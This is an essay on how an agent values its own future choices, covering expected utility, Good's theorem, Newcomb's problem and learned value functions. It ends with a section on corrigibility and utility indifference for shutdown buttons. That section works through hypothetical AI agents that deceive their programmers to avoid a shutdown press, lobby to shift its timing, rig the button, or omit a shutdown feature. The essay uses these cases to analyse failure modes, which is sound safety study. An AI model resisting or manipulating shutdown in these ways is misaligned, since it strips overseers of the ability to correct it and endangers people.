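# How an agent should reason about its own future decisions, and why no formal account is settled

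## How later choices enter an expected-utility calculation

Decision theory is the study of how an agent should choose when it does not know how things will turn out. An agent here is anything that can weigh options and act on one of them. The standard rule is to take the act with the highest expected utility, which is the average value of the act's possible outcomes, weighted by probability. A bet on a fair coin that pays 10 on heads and costs 4 on tails has an expected utility of 3 if the bettor values each unit of money equally.

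A bet on a coin toss is over once the coin lands, but most choices lead to later choices that affect their value. The value of taking a job, for example, depends partly on how hard the agent works, when it leaves, and how the employer responds. To value an act today, an agent therefore needs beliefs about its own later choices, and decision theorists disagree about where those beliefs should come from.

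### What the rule takes as given

Utility is a number that measures how strongly an agent prefers an outcome, and theorists infer it from the agent's preferences among gambles. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015), a traveller likes Cardiff best, Bangkok second and Amsterdam least. If she is indifferent between Bangkok for certain and a lottery with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam, then Bangkok's utility is three quarters of the way from Amsterdam's to Cardiff's. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed in 1944 that anyone whose preferences among lotteries meet four conditions chooses as if she were maximising expected utility. The zero point and unit of the utility scale are arbitrary, as they are for temperature.

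Those lotteries come with their probabilities attached. Weather and markets do not, so two later theories put the agent's own degrees of belief in their place. Leonard Savage (1954) separated acts from states of the world, which lie outside the agent's control. He valued an act $f$ by its outcome in each state $s$, weighted by the probability of that state:

$$U(f)=\sum_s P(s)\,u(f(s))$$

Richard Jeffrey (1965) dropped the separation between acts, states and outcomes and treated them all as propositions. He took an act's value to be the average value of the ways it might come true, each weighted by its probability given the act.

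An agent's own later choice is hard to classify in Savage's scheme. It is an act when the agent makes it, but beforehand it looks more like a state, since it could go either way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists it among the states and gives it a probability when it turns a sequence of decisions into a single table. There is less to explain in Jeffrey's scheme, because the later choice is part of how the first act plays out.

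### The general formula

Suppose an agent takes a first act $a$ and then observes a percept $e$, which is whatever it sees after the act, including any reward. It then takes a later act $b$ and ends up with an outcome $o$. The expected utility of the first act is

$$EU(a)=\sum_{e}\sum_{b}\sum_{o}P(e\mid a)\;P(b\mid a,e)\;P(o\mid a,e,b)\;U(o)$$

Each term in the sum represents one complete history. It is the product of the probability of seeing $e$ after $a$, the probability of then doing $b$, the probability that $o$ follows, and the value of $o$. A longer sequence of choices adds more factors of the same kinds. A decision tree shows these histories as paths, with branches for choices and chance events and an outcome at the end of each path.

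The middle factor, $P(b\mid a,e)$, is the agent's self-prediction, its belief about which act it will choose later. The factors on either side describe the world's response, or how events and other agents react to what the agent does or is expected to do.

Expected-utility theory does constrain these numbers. For each percept, the probabilities of the possible later acts must add up to one. They must also fit with everything else the agent believes, and on learning $e$ the agent must adopt the beliefs it already held conditional on $e$, a rule called conditionalisation. But many sets of numbers meet these coherence requirements. An agent can be coherent whether it is certain of choosing well tomorrow or gives itself even odds. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the theory as a "minimal account of rationality" because it sets aside the question of which beliefs are reasonable.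 The formula uses the agent's probabilities for its own later acts, but the theory doesn't cover how the agent arrived at them.

Some models stipulate how the agent will choose later. A clear example is AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal learning agent. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) reproduces its formula, which alternates between summing over percepts and maximising over acts. The general formula averages over the later acts the agent might take, but AIXI's uses only the best one, so it includes no probability of a later mistake. But AIXI is a very idealised agent, since it is uncomputable and stands outside the environment it reasons about.

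Demski and Garrabrant focus on the embedded agent, which is part of the world it reasons about. Such an agent's action is a fact about its environment that it might learn in advance. If it is certain that it will not do $a$, then $P(a)=0$, and any probability conditional on $a$ is, by the usual definition, zero divided by zero. The expected-utility formula then leaves the value of the rejected act undefined.

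### A buyer who can wait

An example shows how much can depend on an agent's prediction of her own later choices. A buyer is considering an offer. Buying gains her 100 in the good case and loses her 80 in the bad case, and the two cases are equally likely. Declining is worth 0. Buying now therefore has an expected value of $\tfrac12(100)-\tfrac12(80)=10$.

She can also wait. Waiting costs 5, reveals for certain which case holds, and leaves her free to buy or decline afterwards. Let $q$ be the probability that her later choice is correct, and suppose for now that $q$ is the same in both cases.

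| What waiting reveals | Later choice | Probability | Value after the cost of waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good case | Buy (correct) | $q/2$ | 95 |
| Good case | Decline (mistake) | $(1-q)/2$ | −5 |
| Bad case | Decline (correct) | $q/2$ | −5 |
| Bad case | Buy (mistake) | $(1-q)/2$ | −85 |

Multiplying each value by its probability and adding gives the expected utility of waiting, $90q-45$. If the buyer is sure she will choose correctly ($q=1$), waiting is worth 45, compared with 10 for buying now. If she expects to do no better than a coin toss ($q=1/2$), waiting is worth 0. The two options are equal when $90q-45=10$, so $q=11/18$, or about 0.61. She should wait if $q$ is higher and buy now if it is lower. Changing the unit or zero point of her utility scale does not change this threshold.

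I. J. Good proved in 1967 that an expected-utility maximiser will always seek free evidence that may bear on its decision. The proof assumes that the agent learns by conditionalisation and then chooses the best act in the light of what it has learned. For the buyer, the second assumption means that $q=1$. If $q$ is lower, the result can fail. Even if waiting were free instead of costing 5, it would be worth only $90q-40$, so a buyer with $q$ below 5/9 would still do better to buy at once, because she has too little confidence that she would use the evidence well.

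The single number $q$ is a simplification. If she chooses correctly with probability $g$ in the good case and $h$ in the bad case, waiting is worth $50g+40h-45$. That is 5 for someone who always ends up buying, whatever she learns ($g=1$, $h=0$), and −5 for someone who always ends up declining ($g=0$, $h=1$). Both are right half the time, so an agent who knows only that she will be right about half the time cannot work out what waiting is worth. She needs a probability for each later act after each percept.

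The world's response is about as simple as it could be here, because the case is already good or bad and nobody reacts to the buyer. A seller who raised the price on seeing her hesitate would change the factors on either side of the self-prediction. A seller who guessed her choice beforehand would raise a harder problem about what "given $a$" means.

### Two readings of "given"

Robert Nozick published the standard example in 1969 and named it after the physicist William Newcomb. An agent faces a transparent box holding a thousand dollars and an opaque box, and may take the opaque box alone or both. A reliable predictor has already guessed which the agent will choose. The opaque box holds a million dollars if the predictor guessed that the agent would take only that box, and is empty if the predictor guessed that the agent would take both. The agent knows all this.

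Suppose the predictor is right 99 per cent of the time whichever choice people make. Given that the agent takes only the opaque box, the million is very probably there, and the expected payoff is 990,000 dollars. Given that the agent takes both boxes, the opaque box is very probably empty, and the expected payoff is 11,000 dollars. According to evidential decision theory, an act's value depends on what one should expect given that one does it, so its adherents take one box. With these payoffs, taking one box has the higher expected payoff whenever the predictor's accuracy is above 50.05 per cent.

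Causal decision theory values an act by what it would bring about. The prediction has already been made, so the choice cannot alter it. Let $p$ be the probability that the million is in the box. Taking one box is worth $1{,}000{,}000p$ dollars, and taking both is worth a thousand more, whatever $p$ is, so the causal theorist takes both. According to the history in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory*, Robert Stalnaker proposed in a 1972 letter that the expected-utility calculation should use the probability that a state would obtain if one performed the act, instead of the probability of the state given the act. Allan Gibbard and William Harper developed the idea in 1978 and distinguished the two theories. David Lewis reached the same verdict in 1981 by a different method, averaging over hypotheses about how the things an agent cares about depend causally on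 what it does.

The usual complaint against the causal theory is that people who take one box end up richer. Its defenders answer that the problem is set up to reward irrationality, and that even a one-boxer who finds a million would have had a thousand more by taking both. Some add that it could be rational to cultivate a disposition to take one box beforehand, even though the act itself would still be irrational. However, Wolfgang Spohn's *Reversing 30 years of discussion* defends taking one box within causal decision theory, using "reflexive" models that represent how the agent's decision situation causes its actions.

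The general formula, as written above, has the evidential reading. A causal theorist would replace each conditional probability with a probability of what would happen if the agent acted. For the buyer the two readings agree so long as her choice to wait is not a sign of anything else. They could disagree about $q$ itself if waiting were a symptom of chronic indecision, because waiting would then be evidence that she will choose badly later without being a cause of it. (Some philosophers would object even to this way of putting it, since they deny that a deliberating agent has probabilities for its own acts.)

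### Act by act, or all at once

Even once the meaning of "given" is settled, an agent can apply the theory in two ways to a life that contains more than one choice. Benja's *Why you must maximize expected utility* (2012), a post that argues for the theory from its axioms, describes both at the end. The agent can apply the theory afresh at each point to the acts then available. The outcome also depends on its later acts, but the agent knows it will still be following decision theory then, so it can foresee what it will do in each situation and take that into account now. Alternatively, the agent can calculate once, choose the complete policy with the highest expected utility, and stick to it. A policy, or plan, is a rule that fixes an act for every situation the agent might meet; Benja describes it as a giant lookup table.

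Under both methods, the buyer should wait and then buy only in the good case, a plan with a value of 45. Both also set $q=1$, but on different assumptions. The buyer who chooses act by act is sure that she will still be reasoning well tomorrow. The buyer who chooses a policy assumes that she will carry out the policy, which fixes tomorrow's act. Neither method explains why someone with a record of changing her mind for the worse should make the assumption it requires.

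Benja leaves it as an exercise whether the difference between the methods ever matters, and the readers who replied disagreed with one another. One held that working everything out in advance must give the same results as working it out along the way. Another pointed to known puzzles in which the results differ. A third thought that "apply decision theory at each point" was underspecified until the theory was identified as causal, evidential or something else. This seems right, because the agent's forecast of its later acts depends on which theory it expects to use.

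### An unsettled question

In *Reflexive decision theory is an unsolved problem*, Kennaway defines a reflexive decision theory as one that lets an agent use information about its own future decisions when making them, and claims that no such theory is generally accepted. Proponents of each candidate have counterexamples to all the others, and they still disagree. Andy Egan published counterexamples to both causal and evidential decision theory in 2007 and called for a better theory, but did not offer one. Kennaway compares the situation to set theory after Russell's paradox, before mathematicians had found a principle that kept the contradictions out.

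*UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever* reaches a similar view from within one of the rival programmes, updateless choice, in which an agent follows the policy that looked best before it received its present information. The post expresses doubt about whether that approach is even on the right track, and reports more open problems now than when the dispute was only between causal and evidential theory. Both sources are forum posts by participants, not surveys of the profession, but the published dispute over Newcomb's problem has lasted more than fifty years, which is consistent with what they report.

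The buyer's problem is milder than the ones Kennaway has in mind. She uses her forecast of tomorrow's choice to make today's, so the forecast need not affect the choice it predicts. She still needs a value for $q$, and there are four main proposals for finding one. She can include the later choice in the value she assigns to having waited, in which case $q$ never appears as a separate number. She can choose a whole plan today and set $q$ to 1 on the basis of that plan. She can predict her later choice from the preferences she will have then, which gives a high $q$ if her preferences will stay the same and a low one if she expects to want something else. Or she can learn $q$ from experience, as she would learn anyone else's habits. If she has chosen well on 12 of 20 similar occasions, she might set $q$ at 0.6, and on these figures she should buy now.

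## Leaving later choices inside the value of an outcome

Under the first proposal, the buyer treats "I have waited" as an outcome and assigns it a single utility, as she might to a holiday or a sum of money, without predicting what she will choose later. She then compares that utility with the 10 she expects from buying now. The best argument for this is that everyone has to do something like it, because nobody can work out all their later choices in advance.

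### Two proverbs

Savage (1972) made the argument with two proverbs in *Foundations of Statistics*, first published in 1954. A person who followed "Look before you leap" to the letter would consider every possible policy for the rest of his life, in full detail and for every way the world might turn out, and settle on one now. Savage called this "utterly ridiculous". He objected that no human being could carry out the task, not that the person might come to regret the policy. He thought people could not even plan a picnic or play chess this way.

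A rough count of plans supports his claim. Suppose someone faces ten yes-or-no choices in a row and makes one yes-or-no observation between each choice and the next. A complete plan has to specify a choice in each of 1,023 possible situations, so there are $2^{1023}$ possible plans, a number with 308 digits.

The opposing proverb is "You can cross that bridge when you come to it". Savage thought that people who follow it still look before they leap, but within a simplified problem, which he called a small world, that leaves out most of life. He could state no general rule for choosing a small world, and thought the choice was a matter of judgement and experience. Grant and Quiggin (2008), in *Bounded rationality and small worlds*, later looked for conditions under which a limited decision-maker's picture of the world is an adequate small world for a given decision. Her picture grows as she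 becomes aware of more.

An agent can leave its later choices unexamined without violating expected-utility theory. As *Bounded Rationality*, a chapter of the textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, points out, the theory specifies which act to choose but not how the agent should arrive at it. Stopping to calculate is itself an act, and if it takes time or effort, one of the other acts generally has a higher expected utility. Habits and settled intentions often lead to good acts with very little of either. A rough value for "I have waited" could do the same for the buyer, provided it is close to right.

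### The forecast inside the number

Savage's omelette example shows how a list of outcomes can assume a later choice without stating it. A cook is finishing an omelette with five good eggs already in the bowl, and a sixth, still unbroken, may be rotten. He can break it into the bowl, throw it away, or break it into a saucer to inspect it. Savage lists two outcomes for the saucer: a six-egg omelette and a saucer to wash if the egg is good, and a five-egg omelette and a saucer to wash if it is rotten. He doesn't list the outcome in which the cook sees that the egg is rotten and tips it into the bowl anyway. The cook has to make a second decision after inspecting the egg, and the two listed outcomes are correct only if he makes it well.

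This assumption is safe for eggs but less safe in Savage's other main example, in which Jones must choose between buying a sedan, buying a convertible and keeping his thousand dollars. The simplest analysis treats these as three definite enjoyments. But the value of the convertible depends on whether Jones gets the long holiday he hopes for, and he would regret buying either car if someone in his family fell ill and he needed the money. Owning a car, which the analysis treats as an outcome, is therefore another gamble. In Savage's words, "a small-world consequence is a grand-world act", where the grand world is the full problem of how to live.

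The utility of an outcome in a small world is therefore an expected utility in the larger one. Expected-utility theory ranks acts the same way in both worlds, so long as the utility of each broad outcome is the average utility of the detailed outcomes it covers, weighted by their probabilities. For the buyer, "I have waited" covers four detailed outcomes, whose average utility is $90q-45$. If she assigns it a value of 30 without considering her later choice, she values waiting the same as someone who expects to choose correctly five times in six. Her value is right only if that forecast, or another with the same average, is right.

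Savage conceded that a lottery prize is an opportunity to choose among several later acts, since a cash prize lets the winner decide what to buy. He then proposed to represent each such set of acts by the best act in it, which made a fuller analysis seem unnecessary, "at least in a first attack". For the buyer, this amounts to setting $q=1$.

Giving an outcome a single value can also mislead when its value varies with the state of the world. Savage proved that a small world may satisfy all his axioms and still yield the wrong probabilities. Suppose a convertible is worth 30 to Jones in a dry summer and 10 in a wet one, and he thinks the two equally likely. A ticket that wins the car only if the summer is dry is worth 15 to him, and a ticket that wins it only if the summer is wet is worth 5. An observer who treated the car as one outcome with one value would conclude from Jones's preferences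 that he gave a dry summer a probability of 3/4. Savage thought people were unlikely to be misled by cases like this, but he admitted he had no practical test for them.

The buyer can make a similar mistake. When the good and bad cases are equally likely, waiting is worth 45 if she will choose correctly afterward. Suppose encouraging news then raises the probability of the good case to 0.8. Buying now is worth 64 and waiting is worth 75, so she should still wait. But if she has stored 45 as the value of having waited and does not recalculate it, she will buy now.

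Binmore (2017) argues in *On the Foundations of Decision Theory* that Savage restricted his theory to small worlds because of the work a person must do before using it. On his reading, she starts with snap judgements, considers what she would believe on learning each thing she might learn, and revises the judgements until they are consistent. Savage's axioms apply only after she has finished, and the theory does not model how she does this. In a large world she cannot finish because, as *Making decisions in large worlds* explains, she cannot deal with some problems until they arise. If something happens that she had not properly thought through, Binmore says, she would be foolish not to think again, and she may then reach conclusions she could not have foreseen. This is a problem for using a single value to sum up what she will do, and at least as much of a problem for listing her later choices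 one by one.

### What the buyer loses by ignoring the later choice

The crudest way to value waiting is to look only at its immediate result. The buyer has paid 5 and owns nothing, so waiting is worth −5, and she buys now. A more careful buyer might assume that after waiting she will do whatever looks best today, which is to buy. Waiting is then worth 5, and she still buys now. But if she would choose correctly after waiting, the true value is 45. The second estimate is 40 too low because it omits the value of the information, which exists only because she can buy in one case and decline in the other.

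Option value is the extra value of keeping a choice open, and for this buyer it is also 40. An agent that will choose well but leaves out option value can only undervalue waiting, testing, renting before buying, and other acts whose main benefit is a better choice later, because a free choice among several acts cannot be worth less than being tied to one of them. An agent that will choose badly may instead overvalue these acts. If $q=1/2$, for example, waiting is worth 0, and a buyer who assumed that she would simply buy afterwards has overvalued it by 5.

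### Good's theorem

*Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024) shows that work on the value of information began before Good's three-page note of 1967. The philosopher A. J. Ayer had asked why anyone should prefer a probability based on more evidence if every probability is correct relative to the evidence it rests on, and Good offered his theorem about free evidence as an answer. Frank Ramsey had already proved a similar result in an unpublished note, Savage had proved one in his book, and the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson had published a closely related argument in 1931.

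To follow the proof, let $P(H_i)$ be the agent's probability for hypothesis $H_i$, let $u_{ij}$ be the utility of act $j$ if $H_i$ is true, and let $E_k$ be a possible result of looking. Define

$$w_{jk}=\sum_i P(H_i)\,P(E_k\mid H_i)\,u_{ij}$$

This is the part of act $j$'s expected utility that comes from the cases in which the result is $E_k$. An agent who does not look has to take one act for all the results together, so she gets $\max_j\sum_k w_{jk}$. An agent who looks can choose again after each result. Having learned $E_k$ and updated by conditionalisation, she assigns act $j$ an expected utility of $w_{jk}/P(E_k)$ and takes the act for which this is highest. Before looking, she weights what she will get after each result by the probability of that result, which cancels the division, so looking is worth $\sum_k\max_j w_{jk}$. Good's theorem is the inequality

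$$\sum_k\max_j w_{jk}\;\ge\;\max_j\sum_k w_{jk}$$

The inequality holds because an agent who looks can always ignore the result and take the act she would have taken anyway. The two sides are equal only if a single act is best whatever she learns.

In the buyer's problem, buying contributes 50 from the good case and −40 from the bad case, while declining contributes 0 from each. Without looking, she does best to buy, for a total of 10. If she can learn for free which case holds, she buys only in the good case, for a total of 50, so looking gains her 40. Weaker evidence is worth less. Suppose she instead gets a free report that is right 80 per cent of the time in either case. Buying then contributes 32 when the report is favourable and −22 when it is unfavourable, so she buys only on a favourable report and gains 22 over buying without it. If the report is right only 55 per cent of the time,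 buying contributes 9.5 when it is favourable and 0.5 when it is unfavourable. She should buy either way, so the report has no value to her, but it does no harm.

The theorem requires several conditions besides free evidence. Looking must not change the payoffs or remove any acts. If a seller will withdraw the offer with probability $d$ while the buyer looks, looking is worth $50(1-d)$, which is more than 10 only if $d$ is below 0.8. The agent must also know which results are possible, her later utilities must match her present ones, and she must be certain in advance that she will conditionalise on the result and then choose the best act.

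### When free evidence does harm

Many real agents lack that certainty about their later choices. Suppose the free report is right only half the time, so it carries no information. An agent who meets Good's conditions ignores it, buys, and expects 10. Another buyer knows that if she reads the report she will follow it, buying if it is favourable and declining if it is not. She expects only 5, so she should be willing to pay up to 5 to avoid seeing it.

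For her, a free report works like free waiting with $q$ equal to the report's accuracy, so it harms her whenever that accuracy is below 5/9. The report that was right 55 per cent of the time, which was harmless to a buyer who would ignore it, leaves her half a unit worse off. Trusting a poor source slightly more than it deserves is enough to cause this loss, even if she is neither confused nor weak-willed.

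Someone who argues that free evidence is always worth having, without asking how the agent will use it, implicitly assumes $q=1$.

### Learned values

A defender of a single value can reasonably reply that the buyer need not assume she will choose well, or forecast anything. She can use the average result of her past decisions to wait. Computer scientists store such figures in a value function, which assigns to each situation the total that the agent can expect from that point on. For the buyer who chose correctly on 12 of 20 occasions, the average result of waiting is about 9 if her mistakes were spread evenly over good and bad cases. She buys now, as she would have done with an explicit $q$ of 0.6, but she doesn't need to work out $q$ because the average already includes the effect of her mistakes.

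However, a value of this kind is correct only for the way the agent will in fact go on. Two papers from 2026 that use such values make different assumptions about this. In Halpern, Piermont and Vierø (2026), in *Unintended Consequences*, an agent is unsure how its actions cause their effects. It values an action by the immediate payoff plus the discounted value of the best action available next time, given what it will have learned by then:

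$$\text{Val}(a,\mu)=\mathbb{E}\big[\text{Util}(a)+\delta\max_{a'}\text{Val}(a',\mu')\big]$$

Here $\mu$ stands for the agent's beliefs now, $\mu'$ for its beliefs after the next observation, and $\delta$ for the discount on later payoffs. Taking the "max" amounts to assuming that the agent will make the best use of whatever it learns. Savage made the same assumption about prizes, and here it is repeated at every step.

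*Dual-Frontier* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2026, under review) studies agents that plan with a learned model of the world. It compares two complete ways of behaving, each with its later steps fixed, and warns that an agent that replans along the way is no longer following the course it evaluated. The buyer would have the same problem if she valued waiting on the assumption that she would decide afterward, but then reconsidered and put the decision off for another week.

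A stored value can also keep an agent from discovering that the agent itself has changed. Suppose the buyer with the average of 9 starts using a checklist that would make all her later choices correct. Waiting is now worth 45 to her, but her stored value is still 9, so she always buys at once and never gets the result that would correct it. A buyer with an explicit estimate of $q$ could have raised it on the day she adopted the checklist. Halpern and colleagues describe a similar stable error, in which an imaginary tribe prays before every dawn because its people are certain that the sun would not rise otherwise. The sun rises each day, as they expected, and they never try a morning without prayer. In another example from the paper, an agent considers two models, both false, and switches between two actions forever, because each action produces results that favour the model under which the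 other action is better.

Averaging also discards the reasons for a result. The three buyers below all have a stored value of 9. The last two columns assume that the loss from buying in the bad case doubles from 80 to 160.

| Chance of choosing correctly in the good case | Chance of choosing correctly in the bad case | Value of waiting | Value of waiting if the loss doubles | Best choice if the loss doubles |
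|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 9 | −27 | Decline now |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 9 | −7 | Decline now |
| 0.28 | 1 | 9 | 9 | Wait |

While the stakes stay the same, each of the three buyers needs only the single number. When the stakes change, that number does not distinguish them, but only the buyer who never buys in the bad case should wait. Zhu and colleagues prove a related result about agents that plan with a learned model. When such an agent does badly, the fault may lie in its decision rule or in the model, and no amount of passive experience may be enough to tell which, because the deciding evidence may come only from actions the agent never tried.

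Modelling the later steps explicitly is also risky. Zhu and colleagues show that an arbitrarily small error in a model's predictions can reverse its ranking of two nearly tied acts. The buyer is close to such a tie at $q=0.61$, where waiting is worth 9.9. Raising $q$ by one percentage point increases that value to 10.8.

Zhu and colleagues propose that an agent should follow a reference policy and depart from it only when the predicted gain exceeds the largest error its model could have made. They prove that if the error bounds hold, an agent that follows this rule at every step does at least as well on average as the reference policy, even though it keeps replanning. The rule is cautious because the error bound grows roughly with the square of the number of steps left. Suppose that rewards lie between 0 and 1 at each step and are known exactly, and that the model's probabilities for what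 happens next are off by at most one percentage point. Under the paper's basic bound, the predicted gain must then exceed 0.9 with ten steps left and 3.8 with twenty.

The paper also reports tests on three benchmarks of tool use, in which a language model must choose and fill in the right software commands. With the small model Llama-3.1-8B, the average success rate was 63 per cent without forecasts, 51 per cent when the agent always acted on its world model's forecasts, and 92 per cent when it checked them first. Always acting on the forecasts lowered success on only one benchmark and raised it slightly on the other two. These tests mainly concern whether to trust forecasts of the world, so they are only indirect evidence about forecasts of an agent's own later choices.

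A single value is hardest to avoid when the agent expects surprises it cannot describe. Halpern and colleagues model an agent that knows its picture of the world may be incomplete. For each action, it has a probability $\xi$ of learning something it cannot now foresee, and a single number $v^*$ for what its prospects would be worth after such a discovery. The value of the action is then $\xi v^*$ plus $(1-\xi)$ times its value calculated in the ordinary way. The agent cannot replace $v^*$ with a forecast of its later choices, because it does not know what the options would be. Halpern and colleagues describe $v^*$ as the agent's best guess and give no method for arriving at it.

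How much the guess matters depends on $\xi$. Suppose the buyer is sure that she would choose well among the possibilities she can foresee. If she puts the chance of an unforeseeable discovery at 10 per cent, waiting is worth $40.5+0.1v^*$, and she should wait unless $v^*$ is below −305. If she puts the chance at 90 per cent, waiting is worth $4.5+0.9v^*$, and she should wait only if $v^*$ is above about 6.1.

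## The shutdown-button model and the self-prediction it assumes

Anyone who wants to make an agent indifferent to losing a later choice has to know what that choice is worth to the agent. Suppose the buyer pays to wait, and the seller may withdraw the offer before the buyer learns which case holds. To make her indifferent to the withdrawal, the seller would have to pay her what she expects to gain by continuing, which is $90q-40$, where $q$ is the probability she gives to choosing correctly. That is 50 if she is sure she will choose correctly and 5 if she expects to do no better than a coin toss, so the seller has to know $q$ to set the payment.

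In *Corrigibility* (2015), Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues study this kind of compensation for an artificial agent that its programmers may want to switch off. They call an AI system "corrigible" if it cooperates with its makers' attempts to correct it. An expected-utility maximiser usually has a reason not to cooperate, because it can achieve more of its goal if it keeps running. They look for a utility function that removes this reason, using a shutdown button as a small formal model of correction in general.

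### Two acts and an observation

The agent first takes an act $a_1$. It then makes an observation $o$, which shows whether the programmers have pressed the button and may show other things too. Finally it takes a second act $a_2$. The utility function $U(a_1,o,a_2)$ gives a value to the whole history. The paper defines the second act as the one that maximises this function, given what has already happened:

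$$A_2(a_1,o)=\arg\max_{a_2}U(a_1,o,a_2)$$

The first act is the one with the highest expected utility when this second act follows:

$$A_1=\arg\max_{a_1}\sum_o p(o\,;a_1)\,U\big(a_1,o,A_2(a_1,o)\big)$$

The agent therefore never has to estimate what it will do. The definition supplies the second act, and the formula for the first act treats it as certain, which amounts to setting $q=1$. The paper assumes that the agent has a probability distribution over observations for each first act, written $p(o\,;a_1)$, which accounts for how the programmers respond to that act.

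Soares and colleagues do not specify how the agent arrives at those probabilities, how it knows that it will still be maximising $U$ at the second step, or what it should expect if it might miscalculate. This does not affect their theorems, which concern an agent that has these properties by definition, but it matters to anyone applying the results to an agent that has to work out its own later behaviour.

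The programmers start with two utility functions. The normal one, $U_N$, is a first attempt at stating their goals and may contain mistakes. The other, $U_S$, rewards shutting down. They want to combine them into one function that meets five conditions. The agent should shut down when the shutdown button is pressed, have no incentive to prevent a press, and have no incentive to cause one. Any subsystems or successors it builds should obey shutdown commands too. In all other respects, the agent should pursue $U_N$.

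### Deriving the correction

The obvious combination uses $U_N$ if nobody presses the button and $U_S$ if somebody does. Suppose that carrying on is worth 10, shutting down is worth 1, and the chance of a press is one half. The agent's expected utility is 5.5. Suppose it can cut the chance of a press to one in ten by deceiving the programmers, which lowers the value of carrying on to 9. Its expected utility rises to $0.9(9)+0.1(1)=8.2$, so it deceives them. If shutting down were worth 20, the agent would instead accept the same loss to raise the chance of a press to nine in ten, because its expected utility would rise from 15 to 18.9. Soares and colleagues prove that for any act that sacrifices some utility to make a press less likely, some value of shutdown is low enough to make the act worthwhile. They also prove that for any act that sacrifices some utility to make a press more likely,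 some value is high enough.

In this example the programmers could set the value of shutdown at 10, and the agent would then have no incentive to raise or lower the probability of shutdown. But they may not know the right value when they build the agent, and it will change as the agent runs, for example if the agent wins a lottery and so has more to lose from being off.

Utility indifference, which Armstrong (2010) introduced in *Utility indifference*, replaces the fixed figure with a formula. In the version that Soares and colleagues use, the utility function stays at $U_N$ if there is no press and becomes $U_S+f(a_1)$ if there is one. The correction $f(a_1)$ has to make the two branches equal in expected value, given the first act:

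$$E[U_N\mid O\notin \text{Press}\,;a_1]=E[U_S+f(a_1)\mid O\in \text{Press}\,;a_1]$$

Once the first act is settled, $f(a_1)$ is a constant, so it comes out of the expectation:

$$f(a_1)=E[U_N\mid O\notin \text{Press}\,;a_1]-E[U_S\mid O\in \text{Press}\,;a_1]$$

The first term adds back the normal utility the agent gives up when the button is pressed, which removes its incentive to prevent a press. The second term subtracts the utility the agent expects from shutting down, which removes its incentive to cause a press.

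The correction $f$ can be calculated without circularity, even though the expectations that define it depend on the second act, which depends on $U$, which contains $f$. After a press, $f(a_1)$ adds the same amount to the utility of every possible second act, so it cannot change which is best. The second act can therefore be worked out first, as the one that maximises $U_S$ after a press and $U_N$ otherwise, and the correction can then be calculated from it. With the figures above, the correction is 9, so both branches are worth 10. The chance of a press no longer affects the value of any first act, so deceiving the programmers lowers utility by 1 and gains nothing.

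Writing out the bonus term shows where the agent's expectation about itself enters:

$$E[U_N\mid O\notin \text{Press}\,;a_1]=\sum_{o\notin \text{Press}}p(o\mid O\notin \text{Press}\,;a_1)\;U_N\big(a_1,o,A_2(a_1,o)\big)$$

The $A_2$ in the last factor is the agent's own later act. If the agent were unsure what it would do, that factor would have to be an average over possible later acts, $\sum_b P(b\mid a_1,o)\,U_N(a_1,o,b)$, and the correction would depend on the self-prediction $P(b\mid a_1,o)$. The subtracted term also contains a self-prediction, because the value of shutting down depends on how well the agent does it.

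### When the correction and the agent use different forecasts

The following example does not come from the paper. Suppose the agent's later work is worth 10 if it does the work well and 4 if it does not, and shutdown is worth 1. If $q$ is the probability that it does the work well, carrying on is worth $4+6q$. Programmers who put $q$ at 0.5 value carrying on at 7, so they add a correction of 6 to the shutdown branch to make it worth 7 too. An agent that believes $q=1$ values carrying on at 10, so it still prefers not to be shut down, by a margin of 3. If the chance of a press is one half, the agent will give up as much as 1.5 to prevent it. An agent that puts $q$ at 0.25 values carrying on at only 5.5 and would rather be shut down.

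Simulations in Holtman's *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (2020) show how exact a fixed correction to an agent's reward has to be. The agent runs a toy car factory and gets a reward of 2 for each petrol car and 1 for each electric car, until people press a button that makes each new petrol car reduce its reward by 2. At each step it can give up one car in ten to lobby for an earlier or later press. When Holtman set the post-press reward for electric cars to exactly 2, the agent did not lobby. At 1.5 it lobbied for a later press, and at 2.5 for an earlier one.

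Computing the correction from the agent's own current beliefs deals with the mismatch between the agent and its programmers. The formula in the 2015 paper already works this way, because the expectations in it are the agent's. In the illustration, an agent that believes $q=1$ computes a correction of 9, so it values both branches at 10. Even if that belief is false and the agent will do the work well only half the time, it overrates both branches by the same amount and stays indifferent between them.

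The model still assumes that the agent has a forecast of its own later acts to compute from, and that this same forecast guides its first act. Soares and colleagues note that when there are many steps, the correction needs a bonus and a penalty for every partial history, so it also has to change whenever the agent's expectations about itself change.

Indifference also requires the agent to expect that its later forecast will agree, on average, with its present one. In the same illustration, suppose the agent now believes that $q=1$, but expects to have lost confidence by the time of a press and to put $q$ at 0.5 when it computes the correction. It then expects a correction of 6, and the preference of 3 returns, even though both values of $q$ come from the agent's own beliefs.

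### Failures that accurate self-prediction would not prevent

Soares and colleagues' model rules out mistaken self-prediction, so they do not list it among the failures of utility indifference. Most of the failures they find would arise even if the agent knew exactly what it was going to do.

In one example, the agent's normal utility is 10 if a coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails, whatever the agent does afterwards. It can watch the toss, or it can first build a small arm that presses the shutdown button if the coin lands tails. Watching has an expected utility of 5. With the arm in place, the button stays unpressed only if the coin lands heads, so the expected normal utility given no press is 10. The correction raises the value of the other branch to 10 as well, so the agent builds the arm. Predicting its later act better would make no difference, because that act doesn't affect the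 utility. The agent goes wrong by treating the absence of a press as evidence about the coin. Soares and colleagues compare this to evidential decision theory and suggest that counterfactual reasoning might fix it.

"Corrigibility" describes another failure as harder to fix. The correction cancels the expected value of $U_S$, so when the agent chooses its first act, it gives no weight to how well a shutdown would go. Suppose it is writing the software for heavy machinery on a building site. If making the machinery obey the shutdown button would reduce normal utility even slightly, the agent will leave that feature out, however much damage the machinery might do after the button is pressed.

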